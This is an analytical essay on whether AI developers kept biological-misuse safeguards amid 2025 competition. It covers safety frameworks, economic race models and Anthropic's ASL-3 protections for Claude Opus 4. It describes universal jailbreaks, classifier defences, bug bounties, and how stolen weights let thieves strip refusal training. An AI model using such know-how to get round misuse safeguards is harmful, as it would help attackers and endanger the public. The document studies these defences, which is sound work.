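# Did AI developers keep their biological-misuse safeguards under competition in 2025?

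## What had the developers promised before models became dangerous?

In 2025, the frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. From September 2023 onward, these companies published safety frameworks, which set out the protections a model must have once it reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Nearly all of the frameworks covered the risk that a model might help someone build a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that during 2025 several developers could no longer rule out this risk for their newest models. The companies were competing with one another when they had to act on their promises.

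Most victims of a biological weapon made with a model's help would never have dealt with the model's developer. They would be third parties, meaning people who are neither the developer nor its customers but whom the product may harm. (The companies' own documents often use "third party" to mean an outside auditor.) A familiar economic prediction is that competition erodes protections for third parties first. Erosion here means that a developer dropped, narrowed, delayed or failed to enforce a protection it had previously promised or practised. The natural baseline for measuring it is what the companies had committed to by early 2025.

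### Why biology, and what "uplift" means

The frameworks usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN, but biology gets most of the attention, partly because of how severe the harm could be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones for this reason. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) singled out biological and chemical weapons because their material requirements are less demanding. If materials are a weaker barrier, then knowledge and skill are a larger part of what stops people, and a chatbot can supply the knowledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) adds that the company saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset the new attackers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares twelve companies'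 frameworks and lists biological weapons among the three most common dangers, alongside cyberattacks and automated AI research.

The worry is mainly about novices, because experts who could already make a pathogen are few and gain less from an AI adviser. Novice uplift is how much more a person with little training can do with a model than without it. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes developers converging on a threshold based on novice uplift. A model crosses it when its help "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" that a low-skilled attacker would need.

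Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on what it is compared with. In the policy text that METR reproduces, Anthropic compares full access to the model with the online resources of 2023. It assumes an attacker who has funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. OpenAI's 2025 definition compares the model with the tools available in 2021. These baselines are fixed in the past, so a developer cannot argue that its model falls below the threshold merely because a rival's chatbot already gives the same help.

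Measuring uplift properly is close to impossible. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the ideal experiment. Researchers would ask determined people without relevant training to produce and release a real weapon, give some of them the model and the rest only search engines and textbooks, and compare how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run this experiment, so developers use substitutes. Some have participants do laboratory work that is difficult in similar ways but uses a harmless organism. As of 2024, most just asked the model biology and chemistry questions.

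Such question tests are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not a useful weapons adviser, but passing doesn't show that a model is one. Models were starting to pass. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. They also note that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures would still stop most novices. Developers were therefore losing the test failures they had used as evidence of safety, although the passes were not clear evidence of danger.

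### Guarding the model from its users, and from thieves

Catastrophic-misuse safeguards are meant to stop users or thieves from using a model to cause mass casualties. Those aimed at users are called deployment safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, ban abusive accounts, and run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, which is kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic described real-time classifiers backed by slower, more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for quickly patching new jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to break its own rules. A universal jailbreak works across many dangerous requests, so it is far more useful to a novice who needs help at every step than a trick that works once.

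Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. They matter because a thief can undo the deployment safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment piece explains that anyone who holds the weights can reverse the refusal training, so even a jailbreak-proof model would offer no protection once stolen. The thief also avoids the developer's classifiers, which run on the developer's servers. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, has these weaknesses from release. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that its misuse tests might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with released weights to pass.

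### The if-then commitment

The frameworks share a simple structure, which the Carnegie Endowment piece summarizes as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer first measures what the model can do and compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger protections. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds those protections or holds the model back until they are ready.

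Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the piece, had helped to develop the idea in 2023 and had encouraged companies to adopt it, so he was writing as an advocate. His account does explain why companies signed up. People who thought the danger was imminent could expect real protections soon, while people who thought it was remote could expect to do little more than run some tests. Karnofsky also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to build strong protections because they could not release powerful models without them. The economic prediction is roughly the opposite, and 2025 was the first real chance to see which was closer to the truth.

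The weakness of these conditional promises is that the tests for whether a model has reached the threshold are so hard to interpret. To deal with this, Anthropic promised that unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This is precautionary activation, which means applying the stronger protections because the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, even though it has not found that it has. OpenAI's rule applied to a model that had reached the threshold or that the company forecast would reach it. Google DeepMind set an earlier "alert threshold", a test result indicating that a model may soon reach the actual threshold and should be examined more closely.

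The table gives the biological thresholds in force in early 2025, including those in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).

| Developer and policy | Biological threshold | Required protections |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0, October 2024 | Ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and deploy CBRN weapons | AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment and security standards, against "misuse and model-weight theft by non-state adversaries" |
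| OpenAI, beta version, December 2023 | "High": help that "enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat, or that enables an expert to develop a novel one | No deployment until protections bring the remaining risk to "medium" or below; security hardened against theft of the weights |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0, February 2025 | "CBRN uplift 1": ability to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor", substantially raising that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event | General release only after a company body approves the safety case; recommended security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" |

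The thresholds are similar, but the protections differ more, especially against theft. Google DeepMind thought RAND SL 2, the second of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND, was enough because low-resourced attackers were unlikely to be able to steal a model. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was more demanding. By the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic had to prevent theft by attackers including organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, and it expected the work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

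The developers also differed on what would happen if protections were late. OpenAI said flatly that it would not continue with deployment. Anthropic allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and otherwise promised to withdraw the model or, if security was the problem, delete the weights. Google DeepMind said only that its response "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. Its framework also contained a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its protections or makes them depend on what rivals do. The company might adjust its recommended security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than other widely available models that had caused no demonstrable severe harm. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company reasoned that security was a collective-action problem because one developer's precautions lose much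 of their social value if the others do not take them too.

OpenAI's rule was based on a model's "post-mitigation" score, which measured the risk left after protections, so OpenAI could release a highly capable model if its safeguards lowered the score enough. OpenAI (2025) restated the rule as current in a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit. On 15 April 2025, the company adopted version 2 of its framework, which contains the definition of High capability it used in later decisions. A model has High capability in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough to make a known biological or chemical threat. Novices are people with basic technical training in a relevant field. Before deploying such a model, OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. It also required security controls during development.

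### The Seoul pledge, and who would check

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to follow safety practices that had previously been limited to a few firms. The signatories to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

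That is strong language, but governments had set no thresholds, and the companies chose their own. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed only to start developing shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. The Seoul text set no penalty and appointed no inspector, and it asked companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing their risks. Not every signatory delivered everything it had promised. Of the twelve frameworks that METR counted by March 2025, one, xAI's, was still a draft. Nine contained capability thresholds, eight stated conditions for halting deployment and seven for halting development.

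The companies judged their own compliance. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination" on the capability tests and the safeguards, then shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decided. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations but could not block a release, though the board could reverse one. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its evaluations, at intervals set by the advisory group or when the leadership or board asked. Google DeepMind left approval to internal councils. The public learned the results mainly from system cards, also called model cards, in which developers report a new model's safety tests.

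Developers that assessed their own compliance sometimes disclosed their failures. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its first policy in several ways. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic itself judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

The developers had made their promises when keeping them required little. When Google DeepMind introduced its first framework in May 2024, it described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models" (Google DeepMind, 2024). By early 2025, OpenAI was describing versions of its deep research tool without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices (quoted by METR).

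The race had also sped up by then. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that was not among the original Seoul signatories, released its R1 reasoning model with open weights. In February xAI, founded only in 2023, released Grok 3, OpenAI launched deep research and Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came in March, OpenAI's o3 in April and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May. In July xAI released Grok 4 and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, and in August Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI wrote in its April framework that it could now deploy better models "more often than ever" and that a growing number of labs were producing frontier models. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data-centre investments, and leading AI systems had 700 million or more weekly users. A developer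 that held back a finished model for two months that year could expect at least one or two rivals to release theirs in the meantime.

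## Why would competition wear away protections for third parties first?

The usual reasoning is that markets reward a company for protecting its customers but barely reward it for protecting third parties. A company under pressure from rivals could save time and money in many ways, but competition makes these unrewarded protections harder to maintain.

### What customers pay for

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, applies the standard economics of product safety to AI companies. Buyers who know how safe a product is and care about its safety will refuse to buy a dangerous one or pay less for it. The seller also loses reputation and may face lawsuits or new regulation. So even a company that cares only about profit has reasons to make its product safe for the people who buy it.

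Buyers can reward safety only as far as they can tell safe products from dangerous ones. Askell and colleagues doubt that most customers can judge the safety of a complex AI model. Customers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but that is a poor method if an accident might be catastrophic.

The gap is larger for people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Failing brakes could injure the people in the car, but also pedestrians and other drivers. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. The company doesn't pay for this harm unless a court or regulator makes it, so it spends less on prevention than the harm would justify. Some AI products already have this problem. When courts use software to assess defendants before trial, a biased program harms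 the defendants rather than the court that bought it.

Biological misuse is an extreme case, because the victims may live in another country and the immediate culprit is the attacker. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. They add that existing liability law may not suit AI, because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Victims of an attack would presumably also have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded by using a textbook instead of the model.

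A serious epidemic would also reach the developer's own staff and customers. Askell and colleagues accept that companies won't treat such a disaster as wholly external, though they may still give it too little weight. But a customer who switches to the chatbot with better biological safeguards is hardly any safer, because an attacker can use the other one. Even frightened customers therefore have little selfish reason to pay extra for those safeguards.

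### The externality and the race

Even a monopolist would underprotect third parties. Competition adds a reason to shift resources from safety to speed, according to Askell and colleagues. A company that does so improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', so they have a reason to do the same. The companies may finish in much the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier systems.

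The argument assumes that coming first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues admit that latecomers often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They find it most plausible that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products. In early 2025, frontier AI developers were mostly bound only by voluntary promises, with no penalty for breaking them.

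The AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe and a critic debated online whether competition itself makes AI less safe or whether the problem is that third parties bear the harm. Dafoe had written that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety. The critic replied that competition often improves safety, since makers of cars and baby products advertise their safety and customers pay a premium for it. The critic still expected competition to make AI less safe, but only because unsafe AI harms third parties. If it endangered only developers and their customers, the critic thought, the problem would be small.

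Dafoe answered that they were using the word "safety" differently. He suggested thinking of safety as what is left after setting aside everything that also improves performance. Brakes that help sell a car count as performance under this definition. The remaining safety does nothing to help a company win, so a company in a close race will neglect it.

He also gave a way to measure how close a race is, by how much a company would raise its chance of winning if it invested slightly more in winning while its rivals' investment stayed the same. The extra investment hardly helps if the outcome is decided by chance, or if the company is far ahead or far behind, but it can help a great deal if the competitors are closely matched. The frontier developers of 2025, which released comparable models within weeks of one another, look much more like closely matched competitors.

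Dafoe agreed that an externality can make the race much worse, but said a race can occur without one. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays their bid whether or not they win. The bidders waste money even though no bystander loses anything, and they waste more when the prize is bigger. Similarly, a company might accept a greater risk to itself to keep up.

The same exchange covered seat belts, which carmakers took decades to fit as standard. The critic pointed out that few customers had wanted them. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 percent of its buyers took it. This example supports Dafoe's definition. Seat belts protect the customer, but customers weren't paying for them, so they were part of the residual. The residual also includes nearly all protections for third parties, and any protections for users that they don't notice or don't care about.

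### When a company keeps a safeguard

A simple condition puts these pieces together. A company that cares only about profit keeps a safeguard if

*c* + *s* < *φH*

Here *c* is the yearly cost of building and running the safeguard, and *s* is the profit the company gives up in lost sales because the safeguard delays a release, slows the model down or blocks harmless requests. *H* is the expected harm that the safeguard prevents each year, and *φ* is the share of that harm the company would bear through lost customers, damages, fines and a worse reputation. Society would want the safeguard roughly whenever *c* + *s* is less than the whole of *H*.

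Competition acts mainly through *s*. A user who gets an unjustified refusal will probably put up with it if no other model is as good, but will leave if three others are.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce the predicted order. Suppose a company has two safeguards that each cost $6 million a year. One stops the model from giving its users dangerous medical advice. It prevents $100 million of harm, of which the company would bear 40%, or $40 million. The other is a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. It removes a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, which is $500 million of expected harm, but the company would bear only 2% of that, or $10 million.

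While the company has no close rival, each safeguard costs it $2 million in lost sales, which brings the safeguard's total cost to $8 million. Protecting users is worth $40 million to the company and protecting third parties is worth $10 million, so it keeps both safeguards. When rivals catch up, the lost sales rise to $12 million per safeguard and the total cost rises to $18 million. The company then keeps the safeguard for users but drops the biological classifier, which protects third parties, even though the classifier prevents five times as much harm for the same money.

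Different costs can reverse the result. Suppose the biological classifier costs only $1 million and, even with close rivals, loses only $3 million in sales, because few paying customers ask about pathogens. Suppose also that the medical safeguard costs $15 million and loses $30 million in sales, because it blocks health questions that many people want answered. The company then keeps the biological classifier and drops the medical safeguard, which protects its own users.

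| Safeguard (invented figures, $ million a year) | Harm prevented | Company's share | Cost plus lost sales, no close rival | Cost plus lost sales, close rivals | Under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects users | 100 | 40 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 12 = 18 | Kept |
| Protects third parties | 500 | 10 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 12 = 18 | Dropped |
| Protects users, at high cost | 100 | 40 | 15 + 5 = 20 | 15 + 30 = 45 | Dropped |
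| Protects third parties, at low cost | 500 | 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Kept |

The prediction that competition wears away protections for third parties first holds only if all the protections burden developers about equally, and the actual biological safeguards may have been only a small burden.

A company's expected share of the harm can easily be as low as 2%. A court can't collect more than a company has, so a company worth $100 billion can pay at most a tenth of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. If victims have a one-in-five chance of proving their case, the expected share falls to 2%. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the company's expected loss stays the same, so its share drops to 0.2%. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that companies may give too little weight to the most extreme risks if their ability to pay caps what they can lose, and that the harm may be too large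 for an insurer to cover.

The condition also leaves out conscience. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-seeking to study a kind of worst case, and say they don't find that assumption plausible. People who work at AI companies care what their products do to the world, and that concern will rarely lead them to choose less safety. A chief executive who would count a stranger's death as a loss has a higher *φ* in the condition than the company's accountants would calculate.

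### What the formal models add

Several economists published formal models of AI competition in 2026, and their results are less uniform than the phrase "race to the bottom" suggests.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company's decision about when to release a technology that may be unsafe. The company can release it immediately, or test it for one period and then decide. An unsafe product causes harm *D*, of which the company pays only *L*, and the company can withdraw the product once the harm appears.

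Choi and colleagues begin with a monopolist that has a single chance to release a product. If *λ* is the probability that the product is unsafe, *L* is the company's liability if it is, and the profit from a safe product is 1, the company will release when (1 − *λ*) − *λL* > 0. Greater liability makes it more cautious. They show that the ideal liability is *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the full harm and *C* is the benefit to consumers, measured against the company's profit of 1. If consumers gain twice as much as the company earns, the company should pay for a third of the harm. Paying for all of it would make the company too cautious, since it collects only part of the benefit. The externality argument needs this qualification, though a share of 2% would still be far too low.

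Choi and colleagues then add a second company, and assume that whichever releases first keeps more than half the market. They take the case where an immediate release loses money on average, so that the two companies would jointly do better to wait. With perfect testing, the outcome depends on how the gain from being first compares with that expected loss:

- If the gain is larger than the loss, both companies release early whatever the other does. This is the race to the bottom.
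- If the gain is between half the loss and the whole of it, each company releases early only if it expects the other to. Two companies that release together split the market and therefore the loss, so fear of missing out can set off a race that neither wanted.
- If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait.

Imperfect testing can produce the opposite problem, in which fewer companies release early than would maximize their joint profit. If the two technologies are likely to share the same flaws, each company would like the other to go first and reveal whether the product is safe. Suppose *L* equals the profit from a safe product, both periods count equally, and the first mover keeps 75% of the market. The formulas then allow a race to the bottom when the probability of an unsafe product is between 50% and 60%, and too little early release when it is between 60% and about 73%. Above about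 73%, both companies hold back with or without competition.

These probabilities are far higher than anyone's estimate that a particular chatbot will lead to a biological attack. Below 50%, a company in this version of the model releases immediately even if it has no rival, and its choice differs from society's because some of the harm falls on others. Biological misuse probably belongs in this range, where the externality matters more than the race. The model also fits biology badly because a year without an attack would not show that an AI model was safe. Choi and colleagues leave out investment in safety, so their results apply more to promises to delay a release than to decisions about filters.

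*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Accidents, such as the model giving bad advice or insulting someone, raise the businesses' costs, and both they and the provider can pay for extra safety training. Tsoy found that competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because its access fees don't capture all the value that its safety work creates. In some cases, stronger competition also reduces total safety investment, because the businesses have less profit to gain from investing.

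This supports the critic's point about cars and baby products. But Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the main version of the model includes harm only when it hurts the businesses, for instance through fines or damage to their reputation. In the keep-or-drop condition, competition can raise *φ* for a protection that customers care about, because unhappy customers can switch to a competitor, but it has no similar effect for protections for third parties.

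Companies in a supply chain can also leave safety work to one another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak safety rule imposed only on the businesses that adapt a model can make the final product less safe. The original developer does less, knowing that the law will force those businesses to make up some of the difference. Tsoy's model does not reproduce this effect, so the result seems to depend on how one models costs and bargaining. Laufer and colleagues also found that suitable standards for both the developer and the adapting businesses can leave both better off, since each can then invest without fear that the other will free-ride.

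*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the risk of catastrophe when companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay fixed, adding companies shifts those resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely if someone succeeds. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This is close to Dafoe's claim that racers will gamble with their own safety.

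They also found that giving each company more resources always speeds up development, but below the critical number it can also reduce the risk, because the companies spend some of the extra money on safety. And a company that commits to a slower, safer approach can lead its rivals to slow down too, if they believe the commitment. Karnofsky hoped for something similar from if-then commitments.

Danger can also lead competing companies to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two companies whose capabilities may outrun a slowly rising level of safety. The companies can race at full speed forever if the hazard is low, but not if it is high enough. In that case, the leader may stop at some distance above the safe level until safety or its rival catches up. Racing remains possible even when safety improves almost as fast as capabilities can. *Prizes,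 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh also find restraint harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities.

### Three predictions

Choi and colleagues, Tsoy, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues each treat safety as a single thing, either an amount that a company has or a feature that its product is released with or without. They don't ask which of two protections a company would give up first. The predictions below are therefore deductions from the keep-or-drop condition, not results from these papers, and each holds only if other things are equal.

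1. Developers will erode protections for third parties before protections for users, because less of the harm to third parties comes back to the developer.
2. Developers will erode costly protections before cheap ones. The cost includes delay and lost sales as well as engineering. Holding back a finished model for two months, or putting 5–10% of employees to work on security as Anthropic expected to do, should be harder to sustain than a filter that few customers ever run into.
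3. Developers will erode hidden protections before visible ones, because a lapse that nobody discovers costs no customers and no reputation. Anyone can try to jailbreak a public chatbot and post the result. Hardly anyone outside a company can see how well it guards its weights, or whether it ran all the tests it had promised.

These predictions conflict for a biological classifier. It protects third parties, which makes developers more likely to drop it, but it may be cheap and outsiders can test it, which make them more likely to keep it. Its survival would therefore not refute the externality argument. Its removal would prove little if it had turned out to be expensive. The fairest test of the first prediction compares protections for third parties with protections for users that are similar in cost and visibility. All three predictions would fail if a developer kept an expensive, hidden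 protection for third parties while dropping a cheap, visible one for its users.

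## Did Anthropic keep its commitment when it released Claude Opus 4?

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. It released Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before, although it said in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the baseline for all its earlier models. ASL-2 relies on training the model to refuse dangerous requests and on defences against opportunistic attempts to steal the model.

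According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 protections, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections ready before a model clearly required them, and it expected to need practice in running them. It kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

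Hardly anyone complained that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 too late. The critics argued that it had lowered its own requirements shortly beforehand.

### The evidence behind the decision

The most direct evidence came from a controlled trial that Anthropic described in the system card for the two models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

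The control group scored 25% on average, people using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people using Opus 4 scored 63%, though every participant made critical errors. Anthropic divided each model's score by the control group's to get an uplift ratio, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic had judged beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was reasonable, given how small the trial was. A ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, and Anthropic gave the Opus 4 score as 63% plus or minus 13 points. Even if those 13 points are the spread among participants rather than the uncertainty in the average, groups of about nine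 people leave a standard error of roughly 0.5 on the ratio, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

The trial was better suited to clearing a model than to showing that one was dangerous, because no model could have reached the upper limit of 5. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant the difference between the two scores, which could be at most 0.75.

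The other tests had mixed results. In the virology tasks, a model worked through how to acquire a pathogen, including the design work and the laboratory protocols. Another test measured whether the model could design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial, uplift ratio | Up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
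| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons knowledge, questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA design that works and evades screening | Success for at least one pathogen | No | No |

On the knowledge questions, both models did slightly worse than their predecessors, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Another test, which used virology questions with images, was no longer informative because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the human experts. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but that both models made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model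 they had tried.

The case for leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 was weaker than the case for moving Opus 4 up. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out line on both virology tasks, which put it in a middle range where Anthropic's method called for more evaluation. Anthropic relied on the acquisition trial and on Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 was similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the decision. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that anyone could rule out the threshold for models like Sonnet 4, because the evidence was so weak and models already beat expert virologists on some of the best proxy tests. The trial still offers some reassurance, since Sonnet 4's result of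 42% was well short of the 70% that would have reached the limit.

Anthropic's evidence was still unusually direct for the time. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

### How the protections worked

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the attacker the company had in mind as a novice who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and who therefore needs a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers accurate and detailed. Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard mainly to change a situation in which universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them.

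The central safeguard was a set of real-time classifiers, which Anthropic built in three steps:

1. It wrote a "constitution" that separates prohibited uses of the model from clearly harmless ones, and from uses that may be legitimate but are relevant to weapons.
2. It generated artificial prompts and answers of each kind.
3. It trained language models on these examples to block the harmful exchanges and allow the others.

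Checking answers as well as prompts makes evasion harder, because an innocent-looking question may still produce an answer that the output classifier detects. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold covers all CBRN weapons.

Anthropic expected some attacks to get through, so it added ways to find and fix the failures. More powerful classifiers, too slow to block an answer as it appeared, examined conversations afterwards and could detect jailbreaks that had worked. A bug bounty paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks. By Anthropic's estimate, a skilled tester needed about 50 hours to find a good one, so the top reward came to about $520 an hour. Contractors also monitored public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login keys.

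Once Anthropic knew about a jailbreak, it could have a language model write many variations and train a new classifier on them. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one or two hours, though deploying the new classifier could take days. Anthropic expected to fix many problems within 1 to 10 days, and deeper flaws within weeks or months. It predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. That could still mean up to 73 days a year, but an attacker who needs help for months would find the model an unreliable source.

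Some legitimate researchers need answers that the classifiers block. Anthropic let organisations apply for exemptions and manually checked that each applicant was genuine, had basic security and had followed its rules in the past. It continued to monitor exempt users and could turn the classifiers back on. An attacker could exploit an exemption by stealing an approved customer's key, so the contractors were also looking for leaked keys.

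The security safeguards consisted of more than 100 new controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Company computers ran only approved software. The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are so large, a low limit makes copying them slow and gives the company time to notice. Anthropic did not publish its figures, but at one megabyte per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days. Anthropic described the limits as preliminary and hoped eventually to lower them enough that a thief would have great difficulty finishing undetected.

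Anthropic did not intend the new measures to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or to keep users from learning single, widely available facts such as the formula for sarin. It acknowledged that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little guidance, or who try to make a weapon in a way it had not studied. The security standard did not cover attacks by governments that specifically target Anthropic, or by the most capable criminal groups.

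Anthropic kept ASL-3 in place for its strongest models through the rest of the year. It applied the protections to Claude Opus 4.1 in August, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The Sonnet 4.5 release extended them to the company's mid-range line, which had been exempt in May. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October, stayed at ASL-2. The ASL-3 protections remained Anthropic's standard practice until it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

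### The letter of the 2025 policy

The policy in force on release day was version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025. Its precautionary rule required Anthropic to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 and confirm that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic did both. Whether the protections were good enough is harder to judge, because the standard was vague and Anthropic interpreted it itself.

The policy required deployment safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It acknowledged that readers could reasonably interpret the standard more strictly, for instance as requiring protection against every route. It rejected that reading because the policy also required monitoring and quick repairs, which would be pointless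 if the company had promised perfect defences. That argument is fair, but Anthropic published its interpretation in the same report in which it found itself compliant.

The policy also required tests showing that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic ran its largest human tests on earlier, larger classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons. For the biological classifiers it released, it relied on automated comparisons with the earlier system, its bug bounty and some further human testing. Anthropic disclosed these differences and warned that the released system might be less robust than the large tests implied.

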